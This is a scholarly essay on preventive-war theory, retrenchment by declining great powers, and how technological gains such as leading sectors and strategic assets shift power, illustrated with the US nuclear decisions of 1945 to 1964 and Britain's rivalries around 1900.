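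Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. In one, striking first brings a large advantage, and a state that pauses to negotiate gives that advantage to its opponent. In the other, states dispute something that is itself a source of power. They can keep making bargains over territory if each small piece changes the military balance slightly, but they may fight over a piece that changes it sharply, such as one with a mountain pass.

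By this reasoning, a rival's first nuclear weapon is more likely to provoke an attack than steady growth in its steel output. But a slow shift in power can also provoke one if it lasts long enough to add up to the same loss.

The more destructive a war would be, the larger the sudden shift in power needed to cause it. Powell assumed that fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are disputing. If the states care enough about the future, war follows when the leader's chance of victory falls by more than d/(1 − d). A fall of more than 0.25 is enough if war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, but no fall is large enough if it would destroy half or more.

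Powell also described a reason to attack that does not require any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state might fight because it expects deterring its rival indefinitely to cost more than removing the threat.

### What the challenger can do

Fearon pointed out that a challenger may therefore benefit from limiting its own strength to try to make an attack unnecessary. In 1954, for example, West Germany promised its new allies not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, which made its rearmament easier for France to accept. In earlier centuries, a European state that gained territory was often expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interpreted this custom as a way to keep the balance of power steady enough that no state had a reason to attack.

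The challenger can also pay more now if it can borrow against its future income. In the first example, it gives up the whole prize in the first period, which is still 0.1 too little to prevent war. Borrowing that amount would let it make up the difference. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard model and finds that the terms of borrowing help determine whether a shift in power leads to war.

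A challenger's good behaviour is weak evidence of friendly aims, because a hostile challenger also has reason to cooperate until it is stronger. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, the leader can make cooperation better evidence through limited containment, which reduces what a hostile challenger gains by pretending to be friendly. The leader then has less reason to attack, even if it expects a large shift in power.

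A challenger may instead fear that its rival will attack no matter what the challenger does. Before the First World War, German leaders worried that Britain would destroy their new fleet in harbour, much as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to take the Danish fleet. Such a challenger has good reason to work fast and in secret.

### Hidden programmes

Fearon and Powell mostly treated shifts in power as something that happens to states, for example through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If the leading state can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready. This threat of preventive war removes the challenger's reason to invest, which keeps the peace.

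This deterrence fails when the leader cannot see what the challenger is doing. A challenger may try to build a weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Because the leader knows this, it may attack on suspicion alone, even when the other country has no weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

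The earlier numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. Attacking now gives the leader a total of 1.65. If it waits and there is no secret programme, it can get 0.95 of the prize now and all of it later, for a total of 1.95. If there is a programme, it gets 0.95 now and 0.55 later, for a total of 1.5. The leader does better by attacking if it thinks the probability of a programme is more than two-thirds. A leader that attacked at exactly that threshold, and estimated the probability correctly, would attack a country with no programme one time in three.

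Inspections could prevent such mistakes, but the challenger may not want to be inspected. Even if it has no secret weapons, it may want its enemies to think it might have some, and letting inspectors in may reveal where its ordinary forces are.

### Tingley's experiment

Historians cannot measure how much weight past leaders gave to the future, which makes Fearon's model hard to test on real wars. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested it in a laboratory with 72 students. Each pair divided a prize worth one dollar per round. One player, the riser, proposed a split. If the other rejected it, both paid 20 cents and a computer drew a winner, who received the whole prize in every remaining round.

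The rising player had a 30 percent chance of winning this draw in the first round and a 70 percent chance in later rounds. After each round, the game had a 70 percent chance of continuing for half of the students and a 30 percent chance for the rest. Fearon's condition predicts that the declining player will reject every first-round offer if the chance of continuing is 70 percent, but should accept an offer of 73 cents if it is 30 percent.

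Each session ran the whole exercise twice, and every student played against every other student in the session each time.

| First-round offers rejected | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first run | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second run | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second run | 61% | 35% |

The difference appeared only as players gained experience. In the second run, the evidence for it was fairly weak across all offers (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test) but much stronger for generous offers (p < 0.01). In many experiments on cooperation, players cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Here a longer future made costly conflict more common, because it gave the riser more rounds in which to exploit its strength. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found the same pattern with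 a different model.

The theory predicted the direction of the change much better than the amount of conflict. In the group where it predicted agreement, about half of all offers failed, partly because risers offered too little, an average of 63 cents even in the second run. In the other group, more than a third of offers succeeded, although the theory predicted that none would.

The students also had little at stake, faced no voters or generals, and knew the exact odds in every round. Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue, so the experiment does not test whether larger shifts in power or cheaper wars lead to more conflict.

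### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

Levy cites the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes as cases where the United States expected power to shift against it but did not attack. These cases are hard for the theory to explain because the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons both times and each rival was about to cross an important threshold.

The American government first tried to deny the Soviet Union the means to build an atomic bomb. The United States and Britain had been buying up uranium since 1944, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing weapons information even with Britain. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had already described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought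 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

The United States also proposed an outside enforcer, the most direct answer to a commitment problem. Under the plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

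The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, which would have required the Americans to disarm before they had a reliable way to detect a secret Soviet programme. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union stop its own work and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Each government would have had to trust the other during the transition. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

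Some American officials favoured force. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the atomic capacity of any foreign power it did not fully trust. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace. The administration disowned his speech, and a few days later President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. The air force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, for saying he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

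The debate continued under President Eisenhower, especially after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. The following month, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he thought, they would have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment. This reasoning closely resembles Powell's point about the cost of deterrence. In 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became serious. Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war that August, and his administration's security policy formally ruled it out by the end of the year.

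### The Chinese bomb, 1963 to 1964

President Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China especially dangerous. In July 1963, while his envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a limited ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. China and the Soviet Union had quarrelled by then, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

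American officials studied air attacks and sabotage, including dropping agents from Taiwan near China's nuclear facilities. In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department's policy planning staff advised against an attack unless it was part of a response to Chinese aggression. He thought a small Chinese nuclear force would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and the risks. An attack would probably only delay the programme, and the United States might not have found all the facilities.

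On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. They left open striking if the two countries were already fighting, and acting with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador indicated that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack based on their analysis might have missed the most important plant.

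### Why the United States held back

One explanation is that democracies do not start preventive wars. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argued that none ever had. Levy considers this too strong, though he finds it plausible that democratic leaders face tighter constraints. They have to answer for a war fought now, while a successor may face the consequences of waiting. Truman's public statements are consistent with a moral objection, and NSC-68, his administration's main strategy paper of 1950, said a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. But Kennedy and Eisenhower were both willing to consider force in private, despite any such objection.

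Military limits are a more convincing explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union first. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

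A leader in that position did not have a 90 percent chance of an easy victory. If its chance of winning was 0.7 and the joint costs were 0.5, the left-hand side of the formula would be 0.9 − p_L, which cannot exceed 1 however far the leader expects to decline. The leader's restraint is therefore consistent with the theory, but it does not confirm it, because numbers chosen after the event could explain a decision to attack or to hold back.

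By 1954 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and a large lead over the Soviet Union, so a shortage of bombs no longer explains why it didn't attack. The Soviet Union could by then have destroyed European cities and some American ones. Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what they would do with a ruined country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government. Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, argues that British leaders refused to fight Germany in 1936 partly because they feared the disorder that would follow a victory. Most models of preventive war leave out this problem by assuming that the winner gains what it fought for without having to deal with such disorder.

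American leaders also had other ways to respond to the Soviet bomb. They formed NATO in 1949, decided in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb, and roughly tripled military spending during the Korean War. Levy expected great powers to be reluctant to rely on allies for long-term security, but the United States made an alliance central to its strategy. American rearmament also slowed the relative decline that a preventive war was supposed to stop.

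Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation does not explain the decision not to attack China in 1964, because China could not have struck the United States. The officials who opposed an attack thought that the bomb would change little and that China could rebuild. In the formula, they expected p_L to stay close to p_H. The lack of Soviet support made an attack riskier but was probably not decisive, since the advisers already preferred to let the test go ahead before the Soviet ambassador replied.

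Neither case fits Debs and Monteiro's claim that the threat of attack deters a visible programme. American officials knew that the Soviet Union and China were trying to build a bomb. Both governments went ahead, most likely because Stalin and Mao did not expect the United States to start a major war over it.

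## What declining powers did: research on retrenchment and accommodation, 1999 to 2018

The two cases of American restraint, towards the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes, are too few to show what declining states usually do. Gilpin claimed in 1981 that such states seldom retrench and that leaders who saw a choice between decline and war have mostly fought, but he did not count cases. The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent counted them thirty years later.

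### MacDonald and Parent's count

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, compared the economic output of the great powers since 1870. They counted a case of "acute relative decline" whenever a state lost a place in the ranking and the change lasted at least five years. This gave them eighteen cases. They then compared the declining states' armed forces, alliances and disputes with those of other great powers. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the authors' own summary, gives these averages:

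| Over five years | Declining states | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% (states not in decline) |
| Change in military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% (states not in decline) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |

Declining states were also about a quarter less likely than the average great power to start a dispute or become involved in one. The paper classifies eleven to fifteen of the eighteen as having retrenched. In one to four cases, war broke out close to the change in rank. Democracies were about as likely to retrench as other states.

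These results contradict Gilpin's belief that retrenchment is rare, although much of the retrenchment was mild. The average declining state still raised its military spending, but more slowly than its rivals did.

MacDonald and Parent also claim that retrenchment works. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched regained their former rank, and none of the three that did not retrench regained theirs. *The Wisdom of Retrenchment* (Parent and MacDonald 2011) names those three as France in the 1880s, Germany in the 1930s and Japan in the 1990s. Three states are too few to support the claim. If the six recoveries had been distributed at random among the eighteen states, there would have been about a 27% chance that none of these three recovered. Japan's trouble in the 1990s also had little to do with foreign commitments.

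One of the recoveries, Britain's in the first decade of the twentieth century, is also doubtful. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that German output was still larger than British output in 1913. The First World War probably did more than retrenchment to put Britain back ahead.

MacDonald and Parent revised their count for a 2018 book, which covers nine great powers and sixteen declines. The declining power retrenched in thirteen cases, kept its existing policies in two and expanded in one, according to The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019).

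They graded each decline by how much of the great powers' combined output the state lost in the five years after it dropped in rank, according to *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* (Ma, 2020), a Chinese review of the book. A loss of less than 2 percentage points was shallow, 2 to 4 points was moderate, and more than 4 was steep. They expected a state in shallow decline to economise mainly at home, by limiting military budgets and reforming institutions. They expected a state in steeper decline to also withdraw forces from abroad, settle disputes and hand responsibilities to allies.

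In *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent expected retrenchment to be easier for a state that has capable allies, has little fear of invasion and can give up one commitment without weakening the others. They thought the leading state would be slower to retrench than lower-ranked powers, because its reputation for strength makes it less alert to its decline and more inclined to hide it.

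The book's case studies support only part of this theory. Britain retrenched after shallow declines in 1872 and 1908, and its two main parties largely agreed on what to do. But the two states in steep decline, Russia in 1903 and France in 1925, did less than the theory predicts. Russia avoided deep reform at home, and France could not build an alliance strong enough to contain a recovering Germany.

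In *Twilight of the Titans*, MacDonald and Parent also explain why they expect preventive war to be rare. A shallow decline is not threatening enough to justify one, and a deep decline usually has social and economic causes at home that a victory abroad would not remove. Sparta, for example, defeated Athens and then lost its own position to Thebes. Rising states have reasons to wait too, since a premature war could unite other states against them and disrupt the growth their rise depends on.

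### How many of the cases concern a leader

Castro's *Retraer, o no retraer, ¿esa es la cuestión?* quotes the 2011 article to point out that only one of its eighteen cases involves a leading state. The 2018 book has two case studies of a leading state, both about Britain. American output passed Britain's in 1872, and Germany's did in 1908.

MacDonald and Parent had defended grouping system leaders with other great powers, arguing that any great power in decline can retrench, leader or not. Castro replies that a leader differs because it organised the existing order, and so has the most to lose from change, and because it has no stronger state to rely on. By contrast, West Germany, one of the declining states in the 2011 article, was being defended by American forces when it fell a place in the great-power ranking in 1967.

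Kori Schake, a former American official, makes a similar objection in *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline*, published in Defense One. She writes that Germany may not care much whether its economy is the third or the fifth largest, but the leading state sets rules that a successor could change. She also notes that Britain is the declining state in six of the sixteen cases and Germany is the rising state in eight. The pattern may therefore reflect British and German habits more than decline in general.

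Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, objects to using economic output to identify decline. By this measure neither the United States nor China has ever declined, although Americans worried about decline in the 1970s and China suffered the famine of 1958 to 1962. He would have looked for periods when a government and its critics believed their country was declining, since people act on such beliefs. MacDonald and Parent had already argued that output is an objective measure and that the alternatives do not work across periods and places. Zelikow expects his method to produce about three times as many cases and still support their main argument.

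China under Mao shows how varied those extra cases could be. Zelikow notes that during the famine, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution in the late 1960s, it retrenched and improved relations with the United States.

Ranking states by output creates a more serious problem for testing theories of preventive war. A leader becomes a case only after another state has overtaken it, but a leader planning a preventive war would want to fight earlier, while it was still stronger. If it won and stopped the challenger's rise, it would keep its rank and never become a case. Germany in 1914, which Copeland treats as a declining military power, is also missing because it was gaining on Britain in output.

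Russia's recovery before 1914 shows that successful retrenchment can alarm a rival. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its disputes with Britain and rebuilt its army. German leaders grew more afraid as Russia recovered. Zelikow argues that Russia's new confidence and Germany's reaction to it both worsened the crisis of July 1914, though he does not think the German chancellor was then planning a preventive war.

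The count therefore gives good reason to reject Gilpin's view that declining great powers seldom retrench. It is a poor test of his claim about states whose leaders saw only a choice between decline and war, because MacDonald and Parent did not select cases on that basis. Ma makes the related criticism that the book explains what form retrenchment takes better than why a state chooses it over war.

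### Allison's sixteen transitions

The political scientist Graham Allison was much more pessimistic in *Destined for War* (2017). Of the sixteen cases he examined since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France with Germany since 1990. Allison called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the historian's remark that Sparta's fear of Athenian growth made war inevitable.

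Critics dispute many of Allison's cases. Schake thinks that Germany's rise after the Second World War hardly counts as a transition, since the United States was far stronger than Britain, France and Germany and protected all three. She recognises only one peaceful change of leadership, from Britain to the United States. The cases that ended in war are also open to question. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, its economy was only a fraction of the size of the American one, so Japan was not about to overtake the United States.

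Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, argue that Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 do not fit Allison's explanation. They think the danger comes when a rising state's power is peaking and will soon fade. The Peloponnesian War, which gave Allison's Thucydides Trap its name, is also a doubtful example. Defense Priorities (2022) cites a 1991 essay that, like Gilpin, questions whether Athens was still growing stronger.

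Allison found war in 75% of his cases, and MacDonald and Parent found it in 6 to 22% of theirs. The figures differ mainly because MacDonald and Parent looked for wars close to a change in economic rank, while Allison followed rivalries that could last for decades. Suppose war breaks out in one five-year period in eight, which is within MacDonald and Parent's range. If the risk stays the same, the chance of at least one war in fifty years is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%, so both results could be correct.

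The choice of cases widens the gap. Allison had to judge which rivalries were important enough to include, and historians remember the ones that led to war. A fixed rule based on output also includes quiet changes in rank that few people feared at the time.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Allison records whether there was a war, whoever started it, while MacDonald and Parent record what the declining state did. They count Britain's retrenchment after 1908 as a success, but Allison counts its rivalry with Germany as a failure because it ended in the First World War. Neither figure is a usable estimate of the risk of war between today's leader and its challenger.

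### When concessions make sense

Studies of individual choices may be more helpful than either count. In a 1999 essay on managing the rise of great powers, the political scientist Randall Schweller listed the main responses open to established states. They can:

- fight a preventive war
- contain the rising state with arms and alliances
- join its side
- bind it into an alliance or institution that gives them some control over it
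- engage it, using concessions and other rewards to make it content
- keep their distance and leave the problem to others

Schweller argues that the best response depends on what the rising state wants and how much risk it will accept. Concessions can satisfy a state with limited aims but only strengthen one with unlimited aims, as they did Nazi Germany. Containment can work against a state with unlimited aims if it fears war, but may fail if it is willing to gamble.

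A leader has to guess at a rival's aims, and because of the commitment problem it cannot count on them staying limited.

The usual objection to concessions is that other challengers will see them and make demands of their own. In standard models of reputation, a state that expects many challengers should fight the early ones even over small matters, so that later ones believe it will fight them too. In *Rational Appeasement* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Treisman pointed out that fighting also uses up resources, so a state that exhausts itself in one conflict may attract another challenger.

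A simplified version of this reasoning has a leader and two challengers. The leader is in dispute with one of them over something worth V, and could win a fight for it at a cost of C. The other challenger may then attack, which would cost the leader L. The chance of that attack is f if the leader has just fought, because its forces are weaker, and q if it has just conceded, because it looks timid. The leader's expected loss is C + fL from fighting and V + qL from conceding, so it should concede if

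(f − q)L > V − C

With V = 2, C = 1 and L = 5, the results are:

| Leader's situation | f | q | Loss from fighting | Loss from conceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces stretched | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | Concede |
| Forces stretched, concession looks very weak | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Fight |
| Forces to spare | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Fight |

A declining leader is more likely than a secure one to be in the first situation. It can keep q low by conceding something that plainly matters little to it and moving the freed forces somewhere more important. MacDonald and Parent add that reputation depends on having the means to act, and they compare commitments to cheques, which are worthless without money behind them.

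The formula leaves out the risk that the state receiving the concession will demand more. That risk is greatest if the concession makes the state stronger. In 1938 Hitler gained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, which made the rest of the country much easier to take. Giving up a claim to a distant canal is safer.

Philip IV's Spain kept fighting as it declined. Castro cites its long war in the Netherlands as a case of overextension that MacDonald and Parent's theory cannot explain, since they expect great powers to match their aims to their means fairly quickly.

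### Britain's two challengers

Around 1900 Britain faced several rising rivals and treated them very differently. It made concessions to the United States, the larger economic challenger. According to Works in Progress, American industry produced 50 percent more per worker than British industry in 1870 and twice as much by 1914.

Britain's concessions to the United States began with a border dispute between Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration and claimed a right to intervene anywhere in the Americas. Britain agreed to arbitration, and in 1899 the tribunal awarded it most of the disputed land. Its main concession was therefore to stop resisting American involvement.

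In 1901 Britain surrendered its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British judge on a joint tribunal sided with the United States over the border between Alaska and Canada. The Royal Navy also reduced its forces in the Caribbean. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, had written in 1901 that he would never quarrel with the United States if he could avoid it.

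Britain competed with Germany, whose naval laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for a large battle fleet to be based across the North Sea. In response, Britain combined retrenchment with new technology. Admiral John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904, scrapped many old ships and brought others home. "We cannot have everything or be strong everywhere," he wrote, in a passage that The Federalist quotes from MacDonald and Parent's book. Naval spending fell for several years.

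In December 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*. Most battleships then had four heavy guns, but *Dreadnought* had ten, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. It made all earlier battleships outdated, including Britain's own. This was a gamble because Britain had the largest existing fleet, and Germany could now compete in a new class of ship in which Britain had only a small lead. But the United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar armament, so Britain could not have prevented the change by waiting.

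Germany did not begin building its first dreadnought until mid-1907, and such ships could not pass through the Kiel Canal, which connects its Baltic and North Sea ports, until Germany finished enlarging it in 1914. Germany sped up its building programme after this late start, and in 1909 Britain ordered eight large warships, paid for partly by higher taxes on the rich. When war broke out, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

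Historians disagree about how far Fisher had Germany in mind when he chose the design. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert stress his wish to save money and his concern about French and Russian cruisers. Britain won the naval race, mainly because it built more ships and had more tax revenue to spend on them. Germany also had to pay for a large army, which its leaders gave priority from 1912. Winning the race did not keep the peace, since the war began with a crisis in the Balkans.

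Britain's treatment of other rivals helps explain why it conceded to the United States but outbuilt Germany's navy. Gilpin describes its agreements with Japan, France and Russia as part of the same retrenchment, which freed forces to face Germany.

| Rival | Government | Naval position | British response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy | Growing fleet, an ocean away | Concessions, 1895–1903 |
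| Japan | Monarchy with limited democracy | Growing fleet in East Asia | Alliance, 1902 |
| France | Democracy | Large fleet nearby, falling behind | Settlement of colonial disputes, 1904 |
| Russia | Autocracy | Lost much of its fleet to Japan in 1904–05 | Settlement of disputes in Asia, 1907 |
| Germany | Monarchy with an elected parliament | Growing fleet nearby | Naval race |

Shared democracy may have made concessions to the United States more popular in Britain, but it cannot explain the agreements with Japan and Russia. Distance explains more, because the American fleet could not easily threaten the British Isles, while Britain had little hope of defending Canada against an American army. But France was closer than Germany and still reached a settlement with Britain. Germany was the only rival with a fast-growing battle fleet close to Britain, so the naval threat is the best single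 explanation. However, this explanation was fitted to five cases after the event, and Britain's fear of a German victory on the continent could also explain why it treated Germany differently.

Status mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the naval threat. In *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations*, the political scientist Michelle Murray argues that Britain accepted the American claim to be a great power and refused to recognise Germany's. But the United States wanted primacy in its own hemisphere, which Britain could grant without endangering itself. Germany, in the naval talks of 1912, wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, which might have left France to face Germany without British help.

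American demands grew after the first concession, as opponents of appeasement would expect. After Venezuela, the United States made demands over the canal and Alaska. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, it obtained a battle fleet equal in size to Britain's and the end of Britain's alliance with Japan. Britain accepted both. By then it owed the United States more than $4 billion in war debts and could not have afforded another naval race.

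## Which technological gains threaten a leader: theories from 1996 to 2024

Britain could judge the German naval threat by counting battleships, but a leader has no equally simple way to measure the threat from a rival's gains in chemicals, semiconductors or artificial intelligence (AI). It may therefore spend heavily to defend an industry that turns out to matter little.

The right response depends on how technology turns into power. If most of the benefit goes to the country that invents a new industry, the leader should pay for research and keep the results from its rivals. If it goes to the country that uses an invention most widely, secrecy achieves little, and the leader would do better to train engineers. And if the danger is that a rival controls something the leader cannot do without, the leader needs other suppliers.

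### Leading sectors

In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), Modelski and Thompson argued that bursts of innovation, tied to major wars, determine which state leads the world. They traced lead economies from tenth-century China through the Italian trading cities, Portugal and the Netherlands to Britain and the United States.

Thompson (2012) restates the theory in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*. A cluster of new industries appears in one country, grows quickly and then levels off. Firms in these industries earn monopoly profits until other countries learn their methods, and in the meantime the new industries' growth more than offsets the slow growth of old ones.

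Each leader has at least two such waves. The first lifts it to the top and unsettles the other powers, which makes a worldwide war more likely. The leader tends to win because its profits pay for ships and allies. Its rivals come out of the war exhausted, while it goes on to a second wave of innovation, during which they catch up. Thompson dates the most recent waves as follows:

| Lead economy | Leading sectors | Start-up | High growth |
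|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cotton, iron | 1740–1763 | 1763–1792 |
| Britain | Railways, steam | 1792–1815 | 1815–1850 |
| United States | Steel, chemicals, electronics | 1850–1873 | 1873–1914 |
| United States | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics | 1914–1945 | 1945–1973 |
| United States (uncertain) | Information industries | 1973–2000 | 2000–2030 |

High growth lasted 28 to 41 years in the four completed waves, so a leader has roughly a generation to profit from each one. In statistical work with Rafael Reuveny, Thompson found that growth in the leader's new industries raised its national growth, and that both raised growth in the rest of the world. World growth then reduced the leader's own. This fits Gilpin's view that a leader's technology eventually strengthens its competitors.

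Two of the start-up phases, 1792–1815 and 1914–1945, coincide exactly with the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France and with the two world wars. If Modelski and Thompson used the wars to date the waves, part of the link between waves and wars comes from their dating. Thompson also accepts that the evidence is stronger after the late eighteenth century, a period with only two lead economies to generalise from. If the pattern repeated, the next great war would fall between 2030 and 2050, though Thompson does not forecast one. He thinks the cycle of wars presumably ended in 1945 but could start again in East Asia.

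On this view, a leader should reach the next industry first and keep others out of it for as long as possible. The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote that great powers had become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", a line quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*.

Drezner (2001), in *State structure, technological leadership and the maintenance of hegemony*, argued that a centralised state is a poor choice for pursuing technological leadership, especially for a country already at the technological frontier, because it is more likely to make mistakes that regional or local governments cannot correct. He tested the idea on Britain's rivalry with Germany in the late nineteenth century and Japan's with the United States from about 1980. In both cases, the more centralised country did well at first and then faltered.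 Britain was more centralised than Germany, which was a federation whose member states ran their own universities.

Drezner concluded that a country must be decentralised to stay at the technological frontier, but he based this broad claim on only two rivalries. If he is right, a leader that sets up a powerful central agency to win the next industry may damage the system that produced its lead.

### Why a challenger has to innovate

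The leading-sector theory explains what a leader gains from new industries better than why a challenger would risk a quarrel to enter them. Kennedy and Lim's *The innovation imperative* (2018) examines the challenger's side of the rivalry between the United States and China. A poor country can grow for decades by moving farm workers into factories and copying foreign methods. As it gets richer, its wages rise and it has fewer methods left to copy. It then has to innovate or stop catching up with the leader.

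If so, a challenger's push into advanced industries is weak evidence of hostility, because a friendly challenger would have to do the same. The push may still harm the leader. How much harm it does, and what the leader can do about it, depend partly on how the challenger gets its technology.

A challenger can buy technology, steal it or develop its own. Buying brings the leader's firms income that theft does not, though it may also create a competitor. Either can also harm third parties. Toshiba Machine, for example, was paid for the milling machines it sold to the Soviet Union, while Western navies bore the risk of quieter Soviet submarines. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality, and it is the usual argument for government control of such sales.

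The leader can restrict exports and screen foreign investment to limit what a challenger buys, and it can use counter-intelligence against theft. It has few peaceful ways to stop a challenger from inventing things, so its remaining option is to innovate faster. Blocking purchases and theft may even speed up the challenger's invention, because firms that can no longer buy a part abroad become customers for a domestic supplier.

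Kennedy (2025), in *America's Advantages*, reaches a similar conclusion about American policy. He calls restrictions "defense" and investment "offense". He thinks restrictions on China are important but hard to make work, because their effect varies with the technology and the market for it, some allies are reluctant to join, and some restricted goods still reach China.

Kennedy points out that the United States has a lot to build on. It spent nearly $900 billion on research and development in 2022, and it scored 99.9 out of 100 for cooperation between companies and universities in the 2023 Global Innovation Index. But China's research spending had reached 83 percent of the American figure by 2021. Kennedy considers American investment policy somewhere between inadequate and self-defeating. Even under President Biden, Congress gave federal research agencies much less money than it had authorised.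 He also doubts that the government knows enough about high-tech industries to choose among them, or that the country has enough skilled workers for its plans.

### A formula for strategic assets

A government that does want to choose needs a way to decide which technologies deserve its attention. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, found that officials had used the word "strategic" for decades without agreeing on what it meant. They proposed a formula:

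Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the extent to which companies or individual armed services, left to themselves, would invest too little in the asset or take too many risks with it. Nationalization is the extent to which the resulting gains or losses affect one country and not its rivals, and does not refer here to state ownership.

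Ding and Dafoe score several assets, using 1 for high and 0 for low:

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, since the 1990s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ITER, an international fusion project | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft engines, since 1945 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aircraft engines matter to airlines and air forces. Research is so expensive, and learning to make them takes so long, that private firms tend to invest too little. The skill stays mostly in the country that acquired it, and Chinese defence firms were still behind the best producers in 2021 despite government support. ITER faces equally high costs, but its thirty-five member countries will share the results, so none of them gains on the others and it scores zero on that factor. Because the three scores are multiplied, that zero rules ITER out, whereas adding them would give it 2 out of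 3 and make it look fairly strategic.

Each factor can also take values between 0 and 1. If foreign companies could more easily learn to build good engines, so that nationalization fell from 1 to 0.5, the strategic level would halve even though engines were as useful as before. In Krugman's terms, faster technology transfer makes a technology less worth guarding.

The two researchers describe three kinds of externality, each of which calls for something different from a government:

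- Cumulative. Early producers gain an advantage that later ones struggle to overcome. Stealth fighters are an example, because the knowledge of how to build them is spread through large organisations and a spy cannot simply copy it. The government may need to support producers until they can compete.
- Infrastructure. An asset benefits many users who do not pay its maker for the benefit, as American railways did in the nineteenth century. In the 1930s the German navy developed radar but did not share its work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. Here the government has to get people to share and adopt the technology.
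- Dependency. A few foreign suppliers control something essential. In the First World War the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, the main source of the nitrates it needed for explosives. A stage of a supply chain that so few suppliers control is called a chokepoint. A government can look for substitutes, build up stocks or develop its own supply.

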